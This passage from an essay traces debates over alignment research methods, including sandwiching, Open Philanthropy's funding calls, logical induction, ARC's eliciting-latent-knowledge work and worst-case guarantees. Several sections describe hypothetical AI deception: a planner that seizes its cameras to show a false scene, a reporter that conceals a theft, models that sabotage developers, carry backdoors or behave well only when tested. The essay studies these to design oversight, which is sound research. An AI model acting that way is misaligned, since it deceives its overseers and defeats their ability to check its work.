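In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, argued for something much more ambitious in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She proposed that alignment researchers work directly on models that could already outperform some people at some task. She was speaking for herself, and wrote that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain whether to make this work a priority.

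Cotra's main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. It had been trained on a huge amount of text about illness, and she thought it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But because it was trained to continue a piece of text, it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. She wanted researchers to find out how to get the model to use the information it had learned, and how to tell whether its answers were the best it could produce.

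She preferred "fuzzy" tasks, for which nobody can write a program that scores the answers. AlphaGo Zero, the successor to the 2016 adviser's example, was a poor case study by this standard. The result of each game provides all the feedback that training requires, however strong the player becomes.

Cotra's method for fuzzy tasks was "sandwiching", which places the model between a less capable group of people and a more capable one. Researchers might first train a coding model with demonstrations and feedback from expert engineers. They would then try to reach the same standard using only people who can't code, perhaps by splitting the problem into small pieces or having other models explain technical terms. Comparing the result with the expert-trained model would show how well the non-experts did. This is practice for a future in which no human is expert enough to judge an AI's work.

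Cotra supported conceptual research, including MIRI's, but thought working on large models had practical advantages. Funders and peers could more easily tell whether a paper made progress. Many more people could contribute, since good conceptual work seemed to need a taste that was hard to define or teach. She suggested that the field might absorb a constant share of all machine learning activity, such as 1% or 5%.

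Cotra also answered the argument that others would do such work anyway. Paul Christiano, who was motivated by long-term risk, had led a 2020 project that used human feedback to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Cotra guessed that without him a paper of similar scale and quality would have taken another year or so. This is some evidence against Soares's division of labour, though it also suggests that the machine learning community would eventually have done the work without him.

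Some people Cotra spoke to wanted the experiments to focus on a candidate solution, usually Christiano's. She expected the experiments to shed light on his ideas but didn't want to organise the research around them. She thought his theory needed more conceptual work before most researchers could tell which experiments would test it, and that they could learn plenty about large models in the meantime.

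Evan Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI commented on a draft in which Cotra had written that most MIRI researchers probably considered such work very unpromising or even harmful. Yudkowsky objected that he was more hopeful about it than about most alignment research outside MIRI. He said he had reminded Open Philanthropy that he wished it could spend a billion dollars on the work of Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside networks. Hubinger thought making language models transparent was the most valuable direction in standard machine learning research.

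Yudkowsky disagreed with Cotra about what kind of contact with trained networks would help. He worried that her framing encouraged people to try to improve GPT-3 from outside, with better training signals. He thought the problem was that nobody knew where the model's medical knowledge was or how to make the model apply it. He wanted a call for proposals that stated the problem precisely and left the method open. Cotra revised the draft to say that hers was only one way of framing the problem.

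Hubinger worried that researchers trying to build something useful would spend most of their time on engineering that taught them nothing about alignment. He preferred to ask them to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra replied that people would then correct errors they could spot and never reach the hard case, in which the model knows more than they do. Hubinger found this persuasive, though he still expected some wasted engineering.

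They disagreed most sharply about what a successful experiment would prove. Cotra suggested that a technique that worked in sandwiching, across several tasks and levels of human ability, had a good chance of still working once models passed the best humans. Yudkowsky replied by listing conditions that might have held only in the experiment. The model might have been too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or the researchers might have optimised it only lightly. Its surroundings might also have been the same in training and testing, whereas a very capable AI would change its surroundings by acting in them. He wanted researchers to state such conditions openly. Experiments therefore rest on assumptions too, and testing an idea on today's networks doesn't establish that those assumptions hold for later ones.

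A reader of the published essay questioned whether studying sandwiching required networks at all. A business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract knows what the contract is for but can't judge the drafting, while the lawyer understands the drafting but not the business. The reader argued that people have faced this problem for centuries and still get worse contracts than an owner with legal training would. The reader thought this was already plenty of evidence that sandwiching was hard, and that what was needed was a new idea. Cotra had granted that conceptual progress might be necessary, but she thought attempts at sandwiching could produce it.

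### The 2021 call

Asya Bergal, posting as abergal (2021), in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, published the funder's call on the forum LessWrong that October. Applicants could tell from the title alone that their work had to involve deep learning. The four research directions covered the following work:

- Measuring and forecasting risks. Applicants would measure failures such as reward hacking, in which a system does well on the reward its designers specified by doing something they didn't want. They would also study how the risks change as systems improve.
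- Enhancing human feedback. This direction, which Cotra co-wrote, covered ways to give good training signals on tasks that people would otherwise find too difficult, slow or expensive to judge.
- Interpretability. Applicants might match small structures in a network to algorithms that people can understand, or study neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in doing this with larger models.
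- Truthful and honest AI. The aim was a system that avoids false statements and reports its own beliefs accurately, without doing worse on standard benchmarks.

The directions overlap with views from each side of the spring's argument. Cotra's proposal fits the direction on feedback, Yudkowsky's preference fits the one on interpretability, and Hubinger's fits the one on honesty. There is no evidence that the comments led to the directions, since several people on and outside the staff already held similar views.

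On the application form, Open Philanthropy asked for an outline of the project, "including any experiments you want to run". It also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models. It clearly expected most projects to include experiments, but didn't require them. It also didn't ask whether a theorist's assumptions hold for real networks, probably because the staff didn't expect many proposals that would raise the question.

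The call left out agent foundations and also some theory that is about networks. Open Philanthropy mentioned in a footnote that researchers might use a system's internals or its training setup to argue that its objectives will stay acceptable even when people can no longer give it feedback, but said that the call focused on approaches in which people give feedback throughout training. A mathematician hoping to prove that some way of training never produces a certain kind of goal would have struggled to find a direction to apply under, even though the work would have fit the call's title.

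The call shows only what the staff chose to invite at one time, so the omission doesn't establish how they judged such work. Still, being about networks wasn't enough for work to be invited.

### Assumptions become a criterion

Open Philanthropy's 2025 funding call moved the argument from training setup out of the footnotes and included a research area for the theory of inductive biases. That area came with the funder's most explicit rule about contact with trained networks, a criterion named "Real-world validity". Theorists were to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic conditions, and to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims. Their theories also had to be feasible to apply to systems such as language models.

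The two demands catch different mistakes. Checking assumptions alone would reject too many theorems that start from a false assumption but still predict well, as calculations in physics often do when they ignore friction. It would also miss theorems whose assumptions all look harmless but which fail because one of them matters more than anybody realised. The words "heavily" and "commonly" leave room for ordinary idealisation, but they also leave much to the judgement of whoever reads the proposal.

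The staff thought questions about current language models were better answered by experiment than by mathematics wherever possible. They wanted theory for questions that experiments can't settle alone, such as whether any input would make a model do something terrible. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so nobody can try them all. The staff added that theory may become more necessary as AI improves, partly because people may have reason to distrust what their AI systems tell them.

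Open Philanthropy set a more concrete requirement for work on "more transparent architectures", meaning networks designed from the start to be easier to understand. This was one of the areas with a high bar. Early work could use toy models, but each project had to lead eventually to a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, because it is hard to know without direct testing whether a design makes language models any easier to interpret.

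Pythia-70m has about 70 million weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion, or 2,500 times as many. The capability requirement was therefore low. A new design had to work as a language model, but it didn't have to compete with commercial systems. Researchers also had to show that the new model was easier to interpret than existing ones. Translating a component into English or a logical circuit did not count as significant progress by itself, since one can describe matrix multiplication in English too.

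The rule was looser for research on the nature of agency. The guide criticized past research of this kind as "divorced from real-world AI systems", and the staff preferred proposals that made some connection with experiments. They did not require this connection, partly because the research often concerns powerful systems that nobody has built.

### Four hard cases

The neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, describes what happens to a neural network as its layers become infinitely wide. Suppose a network's output is the sum of n neurons' contributions divided by √n. If one weight in each neuron moves by a small amount δ, and these changes all push the output the same way, the output changes by roughly n × δ/√n, or δ√n. To change the output by 1, each weight has to move about 1/√n, which is 0.1 with 100 neurons and 0.001 with a million. In the infinite-width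 limit, the weights hardly move, yet the network can still fit its data.

While the weights stay so close to their starting values, the output depends on them in a simple, linear way. For any two inputs x and x′ there is then a fixed number K(x, x′), which measures how far a training step on x′ shifts the output for x. These numbers make up the kernel. If f(x) is the current output for x, and yᵢ is the desired output for training example xᵢ, then with squared error f(x) changes at a rate proportional to

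−Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples. Because K stays the same throughout, a mathematician can solve the equation and work out which function the network will end up with. That is just what a theory of inductive bias should deliver.

But a network whose weights hardly move doesn't develop new internal features, and real networks do. If a theorist used the kernel to estimate how likely training is to produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, the estimate would rely heavily on the false assumption that no new features develop, which leaves out how the network comes to represent aims. The guide names the kernel as an idealised limit and calls for research on how deep learning differs from it. The kernel could therefore fail the 2025 criterion as a description of language models but meet it as a baseline for measuring them.

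Toy models raise a different problem, because they are trained networks themselves. The guide defines them as deliberately simplified networks that mirror some aspect of large language models. Researchers have used them to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Three features can share two neurons if each is a direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When one feature is active, its output is at full strength, but each of the others has an output of −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. Setting negative values to zero removes this error. When two features are active together, each has an output of only 0.5, so the arrangement works well as long as features rarely occur together.

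Anyone can train such a network and watch the triangle appear, so somebody has certainly tried the theory on a real network. But its assumptions may not hold for a large language model. The guide pointed out that some features might not be rare, and cited weak evidence that language models represent some things in ways that are not simple directions. It therefore required anyone who used a toy model to explain a phenomenon in language models to name the phenomenon and say why it mattered. Eventually extending the work to an actual language model was desirable but not required.

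Cotra had been less favorable to work on small systems. She thought that work at scale forces researchers to face messy details and was more likely to carry over to more capable systems than work on simple games. One reader complained that she overlooked the value of building toy models of the phenomena that matter. The complaint is fair when a toy model isolates a mechanism that researchers can then look for in a large model, but until they look, testing a theory on a two-neuron network mainly shows that the theory holds for that network.

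Fallenstein and Kumar's work on self-approving software was an experiment that used no neural network. They wrote their reflection principle as code for HOL, a system that checks proofs by computer. The attempt could have failed, and according to Soares, one reason to implement such an idea is to learn whether unexpected problems arise. Unexpected problems did arise in the follow-on project, which went slowly because HOL itself needed further development. The external reviewer wanted to see the principle applied to a specific piece of self-updating software, which nobody had yet tried.

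That would have been a test against real software, but not against trained networks. Soares, who didn't expect practical AI to be built on logic, hoped to nudge researchers who verify programs towards building tools for the safety-critical parts of advanced AI systems. Such a tool might one day be used to prove something about the ordinary code around a network, such as that it never lets the network overwrite a certain file. The theory would then be useful to people who deploy networks, even though it doesn't describe any network. Judging such work by its contact with trained networks undervalues it, and a funder who cares about it has to judge it on applicability.

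At first sight, logical induction has even less contact with trained networks. Its algorithm isn't a trained network or a practical rival to one. Soares had said of the earlier work on logical uncertainty that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms". A reviewer had objected that the algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" took double-exponential time. If that means 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, the algorithm takes about 4 billion steps at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6. Soares replied that earlier ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all, so a computable algorithm was progress.

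Still, a network's probabilities for mathematical statements can be checked. Any number divisible by 6 is also divisible by 3, so divisibility by 6 can never be more likely. One could show a language model many large numbers, ask how likely each is to be divisible by 6 and by 3, and count how often it breaks this rule. This would repeat the AlphaGo comparison on arithmetic. We would learn something about the model but much less about logical induction, which allows a good reasoner to break such rules for any finite time as long as it eventually stops.

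## Worst-case, average-case and long-run guarantees

The theorem about logical induction concerns what a reasoner does eventually. People often group such long-run results with worst-case guarantees, which hold for every case in a stated class. Both differ from average-case claims, which describe what typically happens under a stated distribution of cases.

Quicksort, a common way of sorting a list, can take far longer in the worst case than on average. The program picks an item, splits the rest into those smaller and those larger than it, and does the same to each group. On a million items in random order, it makes about 25 million comparisons on average. But if it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, each split removes only one item, and it makes about 500 billion. The average is the right figure for someone whose lists arrive in random order, but not for a website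 where visitors who want to crash it can choose the list.

### Four meanings of "worst case"

In alignment, the phrase covers several claims. Let B(w, x) equal 1 if a network with weights w does something unacceptable on input x, and 0 otherwise.

- All inputs. For every x in a stated set, B(w, x) = 0. An example would be a proof that no prompt of up to 20 words gets a certain model to explain how to make a nerve agent.
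- All outcomes of training. For every w in T, the network with weights w is acceptable, where T is the set of weights that a training method might produce. The proof would show that the method never produces a model that deceives its developers, whichever of the many solutions that fit the data it happens to find.
- Rare bad behaviour. If x comes from a distribution D, the probability that B(w, x) = 1 is at most ε. A developer might claim that a model sabotages fewer than one in a billion of the tasks its customers set.
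- The long run. For every ε > 0 there is an N such that the error after n steps is below ε whenever n > N. A program might assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic so that the probability of each provable statement approaches 1.

The claim about rare behaviour is formally an average-case claim, since it gives a probability under D. People call it worst-case because it concerns the worst things the network does. A guarantee over all inputs would prove the claim with ε = 0, but the claim can hold even if the network fails on some inputs. A model that fails on only one of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word prompts has practically no chance of failing on a random prompt, but a user who knows the failing prompt can make it fail every time.

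Theorists usually prove long-run guarantees for every statement or environment in some class, so these are easy to mistake for worst-case guarantees. A long-run guarantee requires only that the error on each statement eventually approach zero. The number of steps this takes can differ between statements and need not be known. A program could give a false statement a probability of 0.999 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ steps and still satisfy the guarantee if the probability then dropped to zero. A useful worst-case guarantee would set a deadline, for instance that after 1,000 steps the error is below 0.1 for every statement in the class. A program whose error stayed at 0.05 forever would satisfy that guarantee but not the long-run one, because its error would never approach zero.

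### What the 2016 reviewers objected to

"Inductive Coherence" is about a program M that takes a number n and a mathematical statement f and returns a probability M(n, f). As n grows, the probabilities have to converge to values that obey the laws of probability. They also have to converge along any sequence of statements in which each implies the next.

The adviser who reviewed the paper for Open Philanthropy called this an attempt at "eventually perfect reasoning" and doubted that it had much to do with safety. A program can miss some pattern and still be safe if it assigns suitable uncertainty to whatever it hasn't proved. The paper's standard also permits dangerous programs, because a program can meet it even if it assigns certainty to something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing would correct the mistake. A real system computes for a finite time and then acts on its conclusions.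 The adviser thought long-run properties might matter if computing power were nearly unlimited.

An external reviewer asked how someone who had to decide early could tell whether M(n, f) was close to its final value, and strongly suspected that no program could answer this in general. The reviewer was right. If a program could tell when M(n, f) was within 1/4 of its limit, someone could raise n until that happened and then check whether M(n, f) was above 1/2. The limit is 1 for statements provable in arithmetic and 0 for refutable ones, so the value would be at least 3/4 in the first case and at most 1/4 in the second. The check would therefore separate all provable statements from all refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do.

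Waiting for the limit is also impractical because the algorithm's running time is double-exponential. At a billion steps a second, n = 6 would take 585 years. Another external reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness.

The paper on unbounded delays, by Scott Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about forecasting the results of computations. At each step, a program makes a forecast by drawing on a group of forecasters, and it learns the right answer only after a delay. The delays can grow without limit. One external reviewer showed how easily such delays can prevent the program from doing nearly as well as the best forecaster, which is the usual goal. If the answer for step n takes another eⁿ steps to arrive, a program that has made a million forecasts has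 seen only 13 answers.

The paper therefore assumes that one of the forecasters is Bayes-optimal, meaning its expected error at every step is as low as the observations so far allow. Under this assumption and a condition on how errors are scored, the program's error eventually approaches that forecaster's.

A second external reviewer called the setting "far too general" to analyse or use, and thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The reviewer who had raised the problem of delays found the long-run guarantee very weak and the assumptions very strong, and thought it close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arose from a lack of it. Open Philanthropy's adviser objected to the assumption that the forecaster that does well on short computations is also the best one for long computations. The adviser argued that this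 removes the hard part, because a program can then obviously learn from the short ones.

A setting's assumptions can be too strong because the setting is too general. Very little is true of every pattern of delays, including patterns that hide nearly all the answers, so a theorist who insists on covering them all has to assume a lot about something else.

Soares agreed with nearly all of the "far too general" review. He explained that the program was supposed to receive the results of all possible computer programs, in the order they finish, and learn to predict the predictable ones. This task is so hard that no theorem would have been possible without strong assumptions. But he thought the result was less trivial than the other external reviewer had recognised, and pointed to an example in the paper where a standard method fails. That method weights each forecaster by its total score so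 far.

In a simplified version of the example, someone tosses a fair coin to set the right answer for every step in a batch, and reveals the result when the batch ends. The batches last 1, 10, 100, 1,000 steps and so on. If the batch of 1,000 comes up heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads has been wrong at most 111 times, for a total squared-error loss of at most 111. A forecaster who says 50% every time has lost 0.25 × 1,111, or about 278. The standard method will therefore follow the forecaster who predicts heads for the next 10,000 steps, which have a 50% chance of being tails. The paper's algorithm eventually settles on 50%.

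Soares's main reply was that the reviewers were judging the algorithms as if they were meant to be run, when MIRI was "using simple mathematical models" to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. He thought neither paper was very compelling alone. One showed how to respect logical relations between statements and the other showed how to learn from statistical patterns, but the simple ways of doing each conflicted. Attempts to do both led to logical induction.

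This is a good answer to the complaint about running time, since Shannon's ideal chess player was impractical too, but a weaker answer to the adviser's point about safety. Shannon's model describes the best move in any position, so programmers can compare a practical program with it today. A long-run standard doesn't allow this comparison, because any behaviour up to a given moment is compatible with it. Logical induction is more general than the two papers that led to it, but its central guarantee is still about the long run.

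The adviser on "Inductive Coherence" did not object to requiring good behaviour in unfavourable cases. The worry that a program might be certain of something it hasn't proved is itself a worst-case concern about a system at the moment it acts.

### Algorithms without a failure story

Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisers, went on to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he pursued his own worst-case approach, described in *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021). He wanted to avoid AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most methods for preventing this depend on what networks learn and how they generalise, which may change as networks grow. He therefore looked for training algorithms that were competitive with the alternatives and for which he couldn't tell any plausible story that ended in such an AI.

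In one of Christiano's examples, an AI predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that quietly takes control of the cameras and makes them show a pleasant but false scene. Christiano didn't know whether this would happen in practice, or when. He rejected the algorithm because the story was consistent with everything he knew about the world.

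Christiano's set T includes only "plausible" networks. While testing another algorithm, he imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. He rejected this story because the simulation would have to include the AI's own computer, which is impossible in full detail. But the difficulty came back when he replaced the atoms with another low-level picture of the world that people would find alien. T therefore excludes some logically possible networks but still includes many that an engineer wouldn't expect to see.

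Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) turned the method into a game in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A "builder" proposes a way of training an AI to report what it knows, and a "breaker" describes a case in which it fails. In their example an AI guards a diamond, and people train it to answer questions by labelling videos that they understand. The breaker points out that two different reporters would give the same answers on all those videos:

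- The direct translator puts what the AI knows into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe.

If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that fools the camera, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that all is well. Nothing in the training data favours the translator. The builder might ask the people who operate the vault to plan tricks against the other viewers and label those videos themselves. The breaker answers with a reporter that makes the best inferences anyone could make with human concepts. For example, it checks for all 100 software flaws that an operator might think of. This reporter matches every label but still misses an attack based on physics that no human knows.

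The breaker's cases involve AI that reasons tidily, using a diagram of causes and effects. Christiano, Cotra and Xu expected real networks to be messier. They held that a training strategy must not fail on any possible case, however unlikely, because a strategy that works on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, when there is little time to find another. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the problem as "unsolved in the worst case", but granted that the failures might never occur in practice.

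In 2021 Christiano thought there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy without a plausible failure story, despite the obvious objection that every algorithm must fail under some conditions. He argued that in mathematics and theoretical computer science people surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't, and that a clear example of an unavoidable failure would also be valuable. He thought the best outcome would be a convincing argument for safety, though not a proof, plus some years of failed attempts to break the algorithm, followed by far more practical work than theory. He saw perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insights would come and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to go on at the same time.

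He replied to the complaint that no network reasons as neatly as the ones in his stories by arguing that a technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning. This argument is persuasive for techniques that have to understand all of a network's reasoning, but less so if training would never find the neat network.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates several reasons for assuming the worst that people often conflate. A misaligned AI that chooses its own actions is an adversary. If ten people check its plans for hidden tricks, it will look for a trick they miss, so it is dangerous even if most possible actions are harmless. But the training process doesn't select policies for the harm they would do. If half of the policies that training might find were aligned, developers would have an even chance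 of getting one. For training, it therefore matters how common bad outcomes are, and showing that one exists doesn't establish that.

Shlegeris also describes a reason that fits Christiano's method better. Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message, even though this is usually false, because a system that is secure under that assumption is also secure under milder ones. Someone who works this way can use a failure story to set a standard while admitting that the story is unlikely. However, the standard may rule out methods that would have worked.

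One commenter made that objection to Abram Demski, a co-author of "Inductive Coherence". Demski had suggested in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the game could also use probabilities. The commenter wrote that designing around one speculative danger after another pushes researchers into a "tiny and contorted" part of the space of solutions. For example, ordinary training with rewards might make an AI care about diamonds, as long as the early updates attached to its concept of a diamond and not to its concept of the training process. Experiments could investigate that, but a breaker might persuade everyone to give up on the method. Demski (2022) replied that the builder is free to make exactly this argument, and that any bias lay in how people played the game.

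His reply works for the probabilistic version. In the stricter version, the builder can answer a case by showing that it is impossible or incoherent, but not by showing that it is rare. Demski noticed a problem with the probabilistic version too. A breaker's example may be too unlikely to matter by itself but suggest many others like it. If a hundred independent failure stories each have a 1% chance of coming true, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

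ARC's more recent work involves both worst-case and average-case guarantees. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of its researchers and published on ARC's website, sets out the plan. The central conjecture, in its average-case form, is that for any type of network there is a way to estimate its behaviour from the weights alone that does at least as well, on average over random weights, as running it on sample inputs. Trained weights are far from random, so the estimate may go badly wrong for them. ARC hopes to turn this worst-case problem into an average-case one by describing whatever makes trained weights unusual, so that they become typical of some other distribution. For example, the weights of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing itself, would be extremely unlikely as a random draw, but they are an ordinary result of running its training program.

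For this to work in the worst case, everything a model might do must have an explanation that somebody could in principle find. Someone could disguise a network's weights so thoroughly that studying them would reveal nothing beyond the network's inputs and outputs, so ARC wants to watch the structure form during training. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this kind. David Matolcsi, a former ARC employee, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that any such explanation has a limited capacity, and that deciding how to divide it among the parts of a model looks extremely hard.

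In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The 10% estimate concerns a different goal from his earlier 25–50% estimate and has a deadline, so it isn't a reduction of the earlier figure.

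### What went wrong with classical learning theory

In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy criticized a different kind of guarantee, the "(poor) worst-case generalization guarantees" of most learning theory, and invited theorists to close the gap between these and the performance of real networks. Its example was VC theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began around 1970.

VC theory bounds how much worse a classifier can do on new cases than on the ones it learned from. Suppose there are m training examples, drawn independently from the same distribution as the new cases. Let G be the largest number of ways in which a class of classifiers can label 2m cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

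error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((8/m) ln(4G/δ)).

Suppose someone sorts 50,000 photos into cats and dogs by taking two measurements of each photo, plotting them, and drawing a straight line through the plot. A line can give three points any of the 8 possible labellings, as long as the points don't lie in a row. It can give four points at most 14 of the 16 possible labellings, so the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, is 3. For 100,000 points, G is about 10 billion. With δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.066, so a line that gets 10% of the training photos wrong will probably get at most 17% of new ones wrong.

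If the classifier is a network with a million weights instead of a line, its VC dimension can easily exceed 100,000. G is then 2 to the power 100,000, and the square root becomes 3.33. Such a network might label every training photo correctly and get 5% of new ones wrong, which would not be unusual. The theorem guarantees only that its error is at most 333%, a bound that every classifier meets because error cannot exceed 100%.

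Better constants wouldn't make the bound useful, because the theorem has to hold for all possible data, including photos with labels chosen by coin toss. The network could memorise those labels and make no errors in training, but it would get half of the new photos wrong. Any bound that depends only on the class of networks, the number of examples and the training error must therefore allow an error of at least 50%.

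The no-free-lunch theorem takes this further. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling objects "yes" or "no", every learning method gets half of the unseen labels right. Suppose the objects have three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of object, and a program has learned the labels for six of them. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the program guesses, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last. A method can do better only if some labellings are more likely than others. Open Philanthropy therefore told applicants that an explanation of why networks work so well probably has to cover what is special about real-world data.

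VC theory is close in form to Christiano's demand. Its bound covers every classifier in the class, so it treats everything the network could represent as something training might produce. In practice, training finds some of these solutions far more readily than others, and a theory of inductive bias would describe these differences. Christiano avoids part of this problem by requiring plausible stories, but VC theory has no such requirement. The staff's complaint is therefore mainly about the size of the class. They suggested that theorists make specific, realistic assumptions about the data and how conditions change after training. A worst-case guarantee over a smaller, realistic class would address the complaint as well as an average-case theorem would.

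Open Philanthropy conceded that this gap isn't directly related to the risks of powerful AI. It hoped that closing the gap would lead to better theories of how networks learn and organise information, which might also explain how they behave in unfamiliar situations.

### One failure in a billion

An accurate theory of average performance would still leave out much of what matters for safety. A developer may accept a network that mislabels 5% of cat photos but would not deploy an AI that sabotages 5% of its tasks.

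Suppose a model does something disastrous with probability 10⁻⁹ each time somebody uses it. If its developer runs a million tests, the expected number of failures is 0.001, so there is a 99.9% chance of seeing none. If people then use the model ten billion times, the expected number of failures is 10, and the chance of no failures is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

A million clean tests do provide some evidence. If the failure rate were above 3 in a million, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. But a rate of 3 in a million would mean 30,000 disasters in ten billion uses. To rule out a rate above one in a billion with the same confidence, the developer would need about three billion clean tests.

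All this assumes that the tests resemble real use. After its release, a model may meet situations that no tester thought of. If it can tell when it is being tested and has a reason to behave well then, its failure rate in tests is weak evidence of its failure rate elsewhere. A user may also search for a bad input and publish it. The number of failures then depends on how many people copy that input, rather than on how rare it is among ordinary requests. The website with the sorting program has this problem, and only a guarantee over all inputs would fully solve it.

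### Which worst cases the funder cared about

Open Philanthropy's staff took several kinds of worst case seriously in the 2025 guide. In one starred area, the staff asked for new ideas for "mitigating worst-case behavior of LLMs", or large language models. The usual approach is adversarial training, which means looking for inputs that make a model misbehave and training it not to. Open Philanthropy wrote that this generalises poorly and makes models less capable. It preferred methods that don't require finding the bad inputs, since a thorough search may become infeasible. Applicants had to improve the model itself and not just surround it with monitors, which have their own defects. The staff also thought it might be easier to rule out only competent violations, in which a model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal, than every kind of mistake, which is another case of narrowing the class to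 make a guarantee possible.

Other starred areas assumed the worst about training. In a control evaluation, one team plays an AI that is secretly trying to sabotage its developers, and another team tries to get useful work out of it safely. The researchers don't need to know how likely training is to produce such an AI. In work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, the attacker may change the model's weights at will. These experiments study the worst case, but they don't prove anything about every possible attack. In the area on inductive biases, the staff instead asked how likely a scheming model is to arise, the question Shlegeris thought fitted training best.

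One of the 2016 advisers had also leaned towards pessimistic assumptions. In a review for Open Philanthropy of the paper on unbounded delays, the adviser said that while MIRI was trying to find the right family of models, the adviser preferred to assume that people will get something wrong and to make systems robust to the mistake.

The record is therefore consistent with Open Philanthropy disliking guarantees that don't say when they will take hold and guarantees over unrealistically large classes, while caring a great deal about rare disasters and hostile conditions. But nobody there stated this as a policy. The objections to long-run guarantees come from individual reviewers judging particular papers. The complaint about learning theory is explicit, but it is one item in a list of example projects.

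The evidence on Christiano's method comes more from individuals than from the organisation. Cotra was on Open Philanthropy's staff when she co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and she and Nick Beckstead had commented on a draft of Christiano's post about the method. They evidently thought it worth their time, but that doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy endorsed it. In 2025 Open Philanthropy did count estimating how often a model will do something terrible, an area that grew out of ARC's work, among its favourite topics for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. Researchers in that area estimate the probability of such behaviour over a stated distribution of inputs, so their work concerns rare failures and doesn't require an algorithm that has no failure story.

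## Whether a theory can eventually be checked by experiment

A theory is empirically checkable if an experiment could show it to be wrong, even if that experiment only becomes feasible later. Experiments can't refute a valid proof, but they can refute the claim that the proof describes a particular kind of AI.

Anyone with a commercial chatbot can check today whether training on human ratings makes models agree with their users too readily. A behavior that occurs once in a billion uses would take too many runs to observe in a large model, but researchers can test a theory about it on a small one. The result applies to the large model only if the two are alike in the relevant ways. Other theories can be tested only on systems that don't exist yet, such as the claim that an AI capable of escaping human control for good would behave well until it had the chance. Observing a system can never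 refute a long-run guarantee like the one for logical induction.

### What the funder asked for

An attempt to apply highly reliable agent design to a real AI system was the thing most likely to raise Dewey's confidence in it. He reasoned that if the theory's descriptions would apply to advanced AI, some should already apply to current systems, especially if advanced AI turned out to be similar to them. He didn't know how to get much evidence about AI unlike today's.

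This means a success could raise his estimate much more than a failure could lower it. Suppose again that AI much like today's had a 60% chance and contributed only 5 of his 25 percentage points. If a success on a current system raised the theory's chance of applying to such AI to one half, those 5 points would become 30, and his total would double to 50%. A failure could lower the total only to 20%.

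Soares had hoped that MIRI's track record would provide another kind of evidence. He wrote in 2016 that MIRI chose its problems based on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to pass on, and that outsiders might judge those intuitions more easily once MIRI had a record of solving its problems or failing to. Such a record tests whether the theorists are good at theory. Logical induction was a success of this kind, but it did not reduce Dewey's doubt about real systems.

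By 2025, Open Philanthropy had asked in its guide that people working on inductive biases validate their theories regularly, first in toy models and then in real language models "as early as possible". The staff listed this as nice to have, but the eligibility rule on realistic assumptions also required theorists to verify that real networks don't commonly violate their claims.

The staff preferred research with a link to experiments. For work on the nature of agency, they suggested testing a method for identifying agents in an artificial environment where some degree of agency emerges by itself. People proposing entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence had to show "some opportunity for real-world feedback". They also needed a record of progress in a difficult field where feedback is limited, so the staff evidently expected tests to be scarce.

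### Asking for theory where experiments fail

Open Philanthropy wanted theory mainly to answer questions that would otherwise require an impossibly long search over inputs or outputs, and partly because people might come to distrust what their AI systems tell them. This seems to conflict with the wish to test theories by experiment, since it is unclear what would validate a theory when no experiment can give the answer.

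The two demands are compatible when one method answers many questions and only some of the answers can't be checked directly. For example, archaeologists date old wood by its radioactive carbon. They can check the method on wood whose age they know from tree rings, then use it on wood older than any tree-ring record. The check is good evidence about the older wood because radioactive carbon decays at the same rate in both, but some doubt remains because the amount of radioactive carbon in the air has changed over time.

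The worry about distrust is harder to reconcile with testing. A tiny network can't recognise a test or plan around it, so success on tiny networks doesn't show that a method would work on a system that can. To work on such a system, the method would have to succeed for reasons that don't depend on the system's cooperation.

### Estimating what a model almost never does

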